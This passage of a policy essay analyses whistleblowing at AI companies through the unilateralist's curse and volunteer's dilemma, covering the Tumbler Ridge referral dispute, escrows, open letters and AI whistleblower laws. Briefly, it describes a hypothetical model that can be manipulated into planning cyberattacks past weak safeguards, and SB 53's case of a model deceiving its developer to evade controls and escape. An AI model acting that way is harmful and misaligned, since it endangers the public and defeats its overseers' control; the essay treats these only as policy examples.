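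What happened inside the company is less certain. The Wall Street Journal, relying on anonymous sources, reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the account. According to the summary in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, some of them saw signs of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. Others doubted that the case met the standard for involving the police, according to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reported OpenAI's confirmation that it had considered a referral and decided that the account did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described a human review in a letter to Canada's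 minister for artificial intelligence but mentioned no disagreement among the staff.

Survivors, relatives of the victims, the provincial government and the local school district have since sued. According to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the investigations team recommended telling the police and that the department responsible for public relations overruled it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied this, saying that the investigators and lawyers reported to him, that the head of the other department played no part in the original decision, and that public relations was not a factor. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026), OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss 41 lawsuits, arguing among other things that it had no duty to warn the police.

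Diffusion of responsibility is not the main failure in either side's version. Students in the seizure experiment could suppose that another listener had gone for help. At OpenAI, employees reportedly discussed the account, and some took it to their superiors. The two sides disagree about who made the company's decision and why, but nobody had to assume that a colleague had already called the police.

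The structure is closer to a spoiler case, because if a referral requires approval at every level, the most sceptical level decides. A company has a respectable reason to require approval, since it reduces false reports. If any of twelve reviewers could call the police on her own judgement, and each independently had a one in ten chance of wrongly judging a harmless user dangerous, at least one would report that user 72 per cent of the time. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggested leaving the decision to a single appointed person as one way to prevent the curse. That works only if the person weighs the public's interest fairly, which the plaintiffs say did not happen here.

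Not telling the police can also protect people. Users tell chatbots private things, and most of those who describe violence will never commit any. A needless police visit can frighten or harm someone who is already unwell. People with violent thoughts might also be less willing to discuss them, and so less likely to get help, if they expected every such conversation to reach the police. Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, said the case raised questions about how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*.

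But confidentiality can have exceptions. Psychotherapists depend on it too, yet they can have a duty to warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats. OpenAI has argued that courts should not hold it to that standard, according to Field (2026), *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*.

The right threshold is hard to set. If a mistaken report does a hundredth of the harm that a correct one prevents, a reviewer looking at a single account should report it when she thinks there is more than about a 1 per cent chance of an attack. The same reasoning can mislead a company that handles many such accounts. If one flagged account in a thousand belonged to a future attacker, reporting them all would send the police to 999 other people for every future attacker. The police would probably begin to take the reports less seriously, making the correct one less useful.

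Infobae reports that OpenAI's lawyers say none of the attacker's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, while the plaintiffs say two employees who reviewed the account found a credible threat. Both claims could be true, since someone can pose a credible threat without naming a target. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible because a user may not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. She added that the company would refer the account under the new rules. OpenAI had begun revising its criteria several months before her letter, so hindsight after the attack cannot fully explain the change.

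Responsibility may have diffused in two places after all. If it was nobody's job to look again at accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria, the company could improve its rules without anyone applying them to this case. Several organisations also each had only part of the information. The attacker had reportedly built a simulated mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox, and the police had visited the home several times because of mental-health concerns. General Motors had a similar difficulty with its ignition switch. Such information is easier to put together after a disaster.

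After the company had decided, any individual reviewer could still have phoned the police. An employee who did so would have risked her job and disclosed a customer's private messages against her employer's decision. If several reviewers thought somebody should call, and each hoped someone else would, they were in a volunteer's dilemma. But they may have accepted the decision because they trusted the process, or because their colleagues' disagreement had made them less sure. The information now public isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

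On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that most of the sealed material be made public, including much of the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). The conversations may help readers judge how serious the threat looked, but they can't show why each reviewer acted as she did.

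### Publishing proof of a dangerous capability

Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical company whose routine tests show that its new model can, with a little manipulation, plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to compete, the company adds safeguards that its employees think are easy to get around and publicly misrepresents the test results. In their version, an employee reports the results in confidence to a government agency. Suppose instead that she publishes the full method for getting the model to carry out such attacks, so that nobody can deny the danger.

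She has a serious argument for doing so. A company can dismiss a general warning as speculation, but it cannot easily dismiss a demonstration that outsiders can repeat. Experts could test her claim without trusting her, but the people she is afraid of could repeat the demonstration too.

Her case resembles that of the scientists with the airborne virus. Suppose that 20 people across the industry know the method, publishing it would do more harm than good, and each of them has a 5 per cent chance of mistakenly thinking otherwise. If they judge independently and act on what they think, there is a 64 per cent chance that somebody publishes it, and a later apology or correction would not remove the copies.

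The volunteer's dilemma applies less strongly here. The employee might still lose her job or be sued for publishing. But there may also be a private reward, since the first person to prove a frightening claim will become well known, and in the model of ten insiders even a tiny reward was enough to bring the false alarms back. Even when the personal risk is high, fear isn't needed to explain a colleague's reluctance to publish, because the method itself is a good reason to keep quiet.

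An insider can usually warn the public without publishing a dangerous method. She can say publicly that the company has misrepresented its tests and show the evidence privately to someone able to check it, which keeps most of the benefit of a warning. Publishing the method as well helps only those who would not otherwise believe her, and it gives everyone the means to do harm. She should therefore judge that step by what it adds, not by the benefit of the whole warning.

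Judge Corley's order in the Tumbler Ridge litigation makes a similar distinction. She put great weight on the public's right to see court records but allowed the parties to black out passages with practical instructions for making explosives or other weapons. The public could still learn how ChatGPT had responded to the attacker.

The same order is also a reason to be careful about claims that material must stay secret. OpenAI had asked the court to keep the material sealed, citing a Canadian police investigation, an American law on stored communications, and privacy considerations in British Columbia. Corley rejected all three grounds. According to Infobae, she noted that no Canadian authority had formally asked for the secrecy and that much of the information had already appeared in the press. A company may sincerely believe that a document is dangerous and still define the danger so broadly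 that it covers whatever would embarrass the company. A person who has no stake and can read everything is better placed than the company or a lone employee to decide which passages to hold back.

Publication might be justified if attackers already had the method and only the defenders lacked it, or if the company had fixed the weakness first. An employee could have good evidence of either. But she would need to know what hostile groups and other companies had already discovered, and someone inside one company rarely knows that.

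### Why the act matters more than the motive

The insiders in all four cases could be acting on the same honest belief that people are in danger and that the public or the authorities ought to know. The cases differ in how much the act reveals and in who can stop it if it is a mistake.

| Act | What it gives away | Who can catch a mistake | Likelier failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning in one's own name | Mainly an opinion | Anyone who disagrees can reply, though few can test the claim | Too few people speak |
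| Anonymous warning through a reporter | General facts about the company's work | The reporter before publication, the company afterwards | Too few speak when exposure is likely, with more false alarms as the risk falls |
| Report of a specific danger to an authority | Private facts, to one recipient | The authority, before it takes action | Nobody reports, or a superior blocks the report |
| Publication of a dangerous method | The means of doing harm | Nobody, once it is out | The most mistaken person publishes |

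The study of 30 whistleblowers gives another reason not to rely on motive. At least 87 per cent seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, and at least a third seem to have had a grudge, which means many must have had both. A grudge is a good reason to check what someone reports, but it doesn't make the report false or the recipient less able to investigate. Good intentions don't reduce the harm from publishing a dangerous method either.

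In the earlier case, a mistake does ten times as much harm as a correct act does good, so an insider whose own act settles the matter must be about 91 per cent sure. The threshold is lower if she instead reports to someone who must approve the step, and who rejects 90 per cent of mistaken reports but also 30 per cent of correct ones. Correct reports then bring 70 per cent of their possible benefit and mistaken ones only 10 per cent of their possible harm, so she needs to be only about 59 per cent sure. An insider who is 65 per cent sure should therefore make the report but not take the step herself.

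This effect depends on the recipient being able to tell good reports from bad ones. If the recipient were merely reluctant to act and rejected nine in ten reports of both kinds, the benefit and the harm would shrink by the same proportion, and the insider would again need to be 91 per cent sure.

Insiders often start with a narrow audience and move to a wider one. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83 per cent made their final report to someone outside it. An employer's refusal to listen can justify going to a regulator, and a regulator's refusal can justify a public warning, but neither refusal makes a dangerous method safer to publish.

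## Arrangements that reduce silence without inviting rash acts

The unilateralist's curse suggests that a worried insider should defer to the group, while the volunteer's dilemma suggests that she should speak up. In the model of ten insiders, following either piece of advice can fix one failure while making the other worse.

When speaking cost 0.2, the group raised the alarm 50 per cent of the time when the danger was real and 20 per cent of the time when it was not. If all ten defer by speaking half as often, those rates fall to 29 and 11 per cent. If they all speak whenever they are worried, they catch almost every real danger, but they also raise the alarm 94 per cent of the time when nothing is wrong.

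Milder encouragement would help this group, because speaking twice as often would bring its members close to the best rule they could share. But the same encouragement would harm a group with nothing to lose by speaking, so whoever gives the advice has to know how frightened people already are. Advice that changes only how readily people speak raises or lowers the rates of warranted and false alarms together. To get more warranted alarms and fewer false ones, a group has to change who decides or how much that person knows.

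### One named person or ten pooled opinions

Suppose the ten agree in advance that one of them will decide alone. She speaks if her own evidence is worrying, so she raises 75 per cent of warranted alarms and 25 per cent of unwarranted ones. She can't leave the job to anyone else, and nobody else can act rashly. Alternatively, the ten could pool their evidence and raise the alarm if at least six are worried. The table assumes that anyone who raises an alarm loses 0.2, and that one person speaks for the group when they pool their evidence.

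| How the ten decide | Alarm raised when warranted | Alarm raised when unwarranted | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately, in equilibrium | 50% | 20% | 0.14 |
| Separately, by the best common rule | 80% | 40% | 0.18 |
| One named person decides | 75% | 25% | 0.24 |
| Six of ten must be worried | 92% | 2% | 0.44 |

Bostrom and colleagues discuss both ideas as ways to lift the curse. In their deliberately silly example of a named decider, the tallest person able to act follows her own judgement and everyone else holds back. In their bell-curve model with five people, a step worth −1 goes ahead 58 per cent of the time if each acts on their own estimate. By the same formulas, it goes ahead 16 per cent of the time if only the tallest may act, 3 per cent after a majority vote, and about 1 per cent if the five average their estimates. But the group then misses good steps worth +1 at those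 same rates, whereas it almost never misses them when each acts on their own estimate.

As they point out, the tallest person may be biased or mistaken, and few groups would accept the rule. It is more practical to choose somebody for her job, such as a head of safety, but she has to be willing to speak. Suppose the other nine leave everything to her once they know it is her responsibility. If she keeps quiet about two worries in five, perhaps because her bonus depends on the launch, the group does about as badly as if it had chosen nobody.

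When managers appoint a head of safety, they can choose someone agreeable. Selecting by height has the advantage of making that difficult, and drawing lots among qualified staff every few months would do the same.

Pooling needs more from the group. The ten must have separate evidence, not one shared test report, and they must be able to answer honestly. If half of the worried insiders hide their worry, a rule that requires six people to report worry catches only 13 per cent of real dangers. An organiser who knew this could lower the threshold to three, which would catch 79 per cent but give false alarms 12 per cent of the time.

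The number of worried insiders needed to raise an alarm should also depend on the stakes. If a warranted alarm does ten times as much good as a false one does harm, four out of ten are enough. The group then raises an alarm in 99.6 per cent of cases where one is warranted and 22 per cent of cases where it is not. Careful insiders who faced the same stakes and had nothing to lose personally by speaking up, but who did not talk to each other, caught about as many real dangers but raised an alarm in 77 per cent of cases where there was no danger.

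Scientists have replaced separate decisions with a joint one before. In mid-1974, as Bostrom and colleagues recount, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they broadly agreed on guidelines. Those scientists could meet openly, but employees who want to compare worries about their own company may not feel free to.

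A vote also doesn't settle who will act. If ten colleagues agree that somebody should warn the regulator, each can still hope that another will send the letter. They have avoided the unilateralist's curse but still face the volunteer's dilemma, so they need to choose who will send the letter before they vote.

### Making the report somebody's job

A legal duty to report can settle in advance who must report, and California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, places that duty on companies. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, shows that a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must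 also send the office regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The penalty for failing to report can reach $1 million per violation.

The duty to report works against both silence and rash acts. A compliance officer who files the report is doing her job rather than accusing her employer, so she risks little personally. The report goes to an office that can examine it, and it is exempt from the state's public records law, so a mistaken report need not cause a public scare.

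But SB 53 makes the company responsible for reporting, not a particular employee. Unless an AI company names the employee who must send the report and gives her access to the test results, nobody may be clearly in charge, as happened at General Motors.

The definition of an incident is narrow too. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. An escape that hurts nobody and does no enormous damage counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An employee may therefore see a near miss that nobody has a duty to report.

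If the duty is too strict, the named officer will report everything, and the recipient will learn nothing from her reports. Suppose she faces a penalty for missing a real danger but none for a false report. In the ten-insider model, once that penalty exceeds 2.8, she will report even when her evidence is reassuring, because there is still a one-in-four chance that the danger is real.

### A recipient who can check the claim

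Insiders' judgement about whether to speak matters less if somebody competent will check the claim before it takes effect. The recipient in the earlier example rejects 90 per cent of mistaken reports and 30 per cent of correct ones. Suppose all ten insiders follow the crude advice to speak up, but only to this recipient, who keeps their names secret so that they lose nothing by reporting. When the danger is real, somebody nearly always reports it, and the report is accepted 70 per cent of the time. When there is no danger, somebody still reports one 94 per cent of the time, but a report is accepted in only about 9 per cent of all such cases. The average payoff is 0.30, ten times what the same advice achieved when every alarm took effect without a check.

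Companies may object that this exposes their trade secrets. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, answer that an employee can often report that a model is dangerous without revealing how the company trained it. If she needs secret material as proof, American trade-secret law has an exemption for disclosures to officials, to a lawyer, or in a sealed court complaint, but not for disclosures to the press or a competitor.

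The recipient needs enough staff to check the reports. Beri and Baker describe the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. It received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year, and critics say it had only 30 to 50 employees to sift them. That is roughly two or three tips per employee every working day. An overloaded office will reject good reports or pass on bad ones, and either mistake weakens the case for sending reports there.

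California may have the same difficulty. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. Wilson and colleagues add that government agencies have few people with the technical knowledge to understand AI systems, so an official may not understand an insider's claim even if it is correct.

Beri and Baker also recommend an advice service for people who aren't sure whether they have seen a violation. It would let an insider check her reasoning with a well-informed outsider without publishing anything, much as Rotblat showed his calculations to his old professor.

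### Reports that wait for a match

Speaking up first is often dangerous because a company can dismiss one complainant more easily than five. In *Information Escrows* (2012), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed that a person give her allegation to a trusted intermediary, who forwards it only under conditions set beforehand, such as someone else making an allegation against the same individual. Callisto, a service for survivors of sexual assault that began at American universities, works on this principle. A survivor can record who assaulted her, and the matching system responds if another user names the same person.

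Events at Boeing show why an escrow might help inside a large company. According to Wilson and colleagues, ten more employees went public with safety concerns after the death of Joshua Dean, who had blown the whistle on the company. Each had seen hazards, but they didn't know about each other, so none of them could give a full account. Wilson and colleagues think Boeing would have found it harder to dismiss them if they had come forward together. An escrow could have put them in touch years earlier, if they had trusted it.

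Requiring two matching reports guards well against mistakes only if mistakes are rare. Suppose ten people could accuse an innocent man and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly doing so. At least one accuses him 9.6 per cent of the time, but two or more do so only 0.4 per cent of the time. The ten insiders, however, are each misled a quarter of the time, so two or more of them would file a mistaken report 76 per cent of the time. For a technical judgement about a model, an escrow that opens at two reports therefore spares reporters from standing alone but does little to protect the public from their errors. To do that, it would have to wait for more reports or open only to someone who can check them.

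Waiting for a matching report can also do harm. Suppose five employees know of a real problem and each takes ten months, on average, to come forward. The first report arrives after two months on average, the second after four and a half, and the third after almost eight. If only one employee knows, an escrow that requires two reports never releases the report. To limit the harm, the escrow could have a deadline of, say, a month, after which it would pass an unmatched report to a confidential recipient, marked as coming from one person. Someone who thinks people will get hurt next week should not use the escrow.

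An escrow can also help an insider work out which failure she faces. A quick match shows that others were worried but silent, which points to the volunteer's dilemma. If there is no match, that is modest evidence that her colleagues disagree with her, provided they know about the escrow and trust it. Otherwise, she learns no more than she would from any other silence.

### Letters and staff groups

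People can also share the risk by speaking together in public. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) quotes their complaint that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower law didn't help them because it protects people who report violations of the law, and the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

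Even a joint letter didn't remove the fear. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

Two years later, in July 2026, more than 1,100 people, many of them employees of leading AI companies, signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". According to Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown*, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also signed. An employee runs little risk by signing what her chief executive has signed, so the letter nearly solved the volunteer's dilemma for Anthropic employees who agreed with it. For the same reason, her signature is weaker evidence to outsiders of how worried she is than Kokotajlo's willingness to lose his equity was.

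Writing a letter together also removes some mistakes, since anyone who finds a sentence too alarming can refuse to sign until the others change it. But this gives the most cautious signatories a kind of veto, and they may weaken the letter to a general request that nobody could object to.

A letter is still a poor vote because it records only the people who agree. In the ten-insider model, if the organisers approach ten colleagues and six sign, the odds are 9 to 1 that the alarm is warranted. If they approach twelve and six sign, the odds are even. Readers see six names in both cases. Organisers could correct this by publishing how many people they asked, though some people will have refused out of fear rather than disagreement. Letters may also lose their effect with repetition. The Irish Times reported that some AI workers joked they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

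Unlike a letter, a standing group could let an insider learn what others think before she acts, which is the clearest way to tell whether silence or a rash act is the greater risk. One such group is the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced in September 2026. It aims to create stronger safeguards and to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments", according to The Irish Times. Mishkin urged people who stayed in their jobs to ask how to use their leverage. But people who join such a coalition are already concerned, so polling only members will overstate how many colleagues agree. The group would do better to ask other employees as well, and to keep dangerous technical details out of the discussion.

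### Protection and rewards

Protection from retaliation reduces the harm insiders suffer for speaking up. In the ten-insider model, removing that harm led to more alarms, both true and false, so protection by itself works like advice to speak up. This is a good reason to give reports made to someone who can check them stronger protection than public announcements.

Protection against retaliation does little for an employee who can't prove why she lost her job. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said her objections played no part in the dismissal and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her former colleagues may conclude that objecting is dangerous even if OpenAI's account is true.

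SB 53 tries to make such disputes easier for employees. Once an employee shows that her protected report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must give clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. How quickly disputes are resolved also matters. Wilson and colleagues write that when the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett complained of retaliation, the federal investigation took nearly four years, and another three passed before he gave a deposition. He died by suicide before the deposition was finished.

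Some programmes pay whistleblowers as well as protecting them. The SEC gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalty that results from their tip. Bullock and Arnold put the total since 2012 at more than $2.2 billion, paid to more than 444 people.

Paying people to speak can attract weak claims. In the ten-insider model, even a tiny reward for raising any alarm led all ten to speak whenever they were worried. Rewarding only confirmed warnings is much safer. Suppose speaking costs 0.2 and an insider receives 0.27 only if an investigation confirms her warning. A worried insider, who sees a 75 per cent chance of confirmation, expects to break even. An insider with reassuring evidence expects to receive only about 0.07, so she would lose by speaking.

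Beri and Baker similarly reply that false tips waste an office's time but harm honest companies only if they succeed. If false tips often led to fines, companies would gain less by obeying the law, since they might be fined either way. So rewards make a competent investigator more necessary. Beri and Baker also consider whether payment weakens people's moral reasons for reporting, and cite a review that found conflicting experimental evidence. Their own cases can't settle the question, because only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them.

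SB 53 offers no rewards, and California's penalties would support only small ones. A 30 per cent share of the law's maximum fine for one violation would be $300,000, whereas Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity, according to Sayidali and colleagues. A share of fines would also give nothing to someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

### The law in December 2026

In the United States, no federal law specifically protects people who report dangers from AI, so insiders have had to report their concerns under other laws. In July 2024, OpenAI employees complained to the SEC that the company's agreements discouraged them from reporting to regulators. Wilson and colleagues point out that this route depends on the company having broken the law or misled investors. A company that promised nothing about safety might build something dangerous without doing either.

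The table compares two laws now in force with the main federal bill.

| Measure | What a person may report | To whom | Which failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's AI transparency rules | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or certain colleagues able to investigate | The volunteer's dilemma, mainly for safety staff; it limits the curse by not covering the press |
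| EU AI Act, in force | A breach of the Act | The employer, a public authority, and the public under certain conditions | The volunteer's dilemma; the conditions on going public limit the curse |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill | A security weakness, a breach of federal law, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, or the employer | The volunteer's dilemma; it limits the curse by not covering the press |

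SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. It sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The risk of an attack on the scale of Tumbler Ridge, where eight people died, would not qualify.

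The law's special protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but not of dangers that are legal.

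In the ten-insider model, protecting only a few people can work better than protecting everyone. If two insiders can speak freely and the other eight never speak, the two raise 94 per cent of warranted alarms and 44 per cent of unwarranted ones. The average payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.20 when all ten can speak freely but cannot consult each other. But this assumes that those two have evidence as good as anyone's. At a real company, the only person who has seen a model misbehave may be a contractor or an engineer on another team, and SB 53's special protection would not cover her.

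Another weak point is who can receive reports. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with giving employees a secure channel and making companies post workers' rights at work. But the law allows reports to "a federal authority" without defining the term. An insider who has to guess may pick an office with no power to act, or stay silent because the risk of choosing wrongly seems too great.

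Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has extended the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors, former workers and job applicants as well as employees. A person must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true, and she can report it to her employer or directly to an authority, which for the most capable general-purpose models is the European Commission's AI Office. The directive doesn't cover every danger, but the Act requires developers of those models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring one may itself be a breach.

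Unlike either American measure, the directive also protects some people who go public. It covers someone who has reported to an authority and seen no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases, and someone with good reason to think that the public faces an imminent or obvious danger or that the authority would probably do nothing. These conditions let somebody else check most claims before they become public, but they don't let an official suppress a claim permanently by failing to act. The directive's protection is much less certain for an employee in San Francisco whose American employer dismisses her.

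The federal bill is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced. It would protect current and former employees and contractors, whatever their role. A person who suffered retaliation could get her job back with double back pay. If the Department of Labor had not ruled on her complaint within 180 days, she could take it to a federal court, avoiding a wait like Barnett's. She could not sign these rights away, even in an agreement like OpenAI's old exit terms.

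Bullock and Arnold think the bill would probably not protect reports of highly speculative future harms or disclosures to the media. Jacob Coxon's public warning about superintelligence would therefore gain little protection from it. Reporting to Congress is also less private than it looks, because a member who receives a report can talk about it publicly. If an insider writes to twenty members, any one of them can decide for everyone by making the report public.

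The bill has not become law. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September, and that it was still pending on 5 November. A single senator can block a bill under that procedure, which makes the procedure a spoiler case. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has its own section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and Democrats will then control both houses. Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that it is not yet clear what the Democrats will do about AI.

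### When a channel buries the warning

Most of these arrangements encourage an insider to report a concern inside the company first, where a mistake does the least harm and where she can reach the people who understand the system. But a manager can also lose the report most easily there.

SB 53 has some safeguards against this. Large developers must let covered employees report anonymously, and must give each person who reports a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. Officers and directors must see the reports at least once a quarter, except where a report accuses one of them. But only the person who reported gets the updates, so worried colleagues still won't know whether anyone has come forward, and each can go on assuming that somebody has. A company could tell staff how many reports it has received about a system without revealing who made them.

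Outsiders have had trouble judging how well companies' own reporting channels work. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was the only one of six leading AI developers to have published its whistleblowing policy, and none of the large companies published figures on what happened to reports. SB 53 does not require companies to publish these policies, but from 2027 California's Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of the reports it has reviewed from covered employees.

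A published policy can still leave employees unsure which disclosures they could be punished for. OpenAI has said it does not "prohibit" disclosures to law enforcement. Wilson and colleagues observe that this may not amount to a promise not to punish employees who make them, and that it doesn't appear to cover disclosures to Congress.

Wilson and colleagues also quote anonymous employees of AI companies. One expected that using an official channel would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal, and no law against retaliation could easily catch those. Another thought an anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for urgent and serious concerns, but would have preferred a more direct and structured channel. These individual remarks can't show how common such views are. Still, the second employee's reasoning should warn companies that if nobody trusts the internal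 channel, cautious people will stay silent and those surest of themselves, rightly or wrongly, will go to the press.
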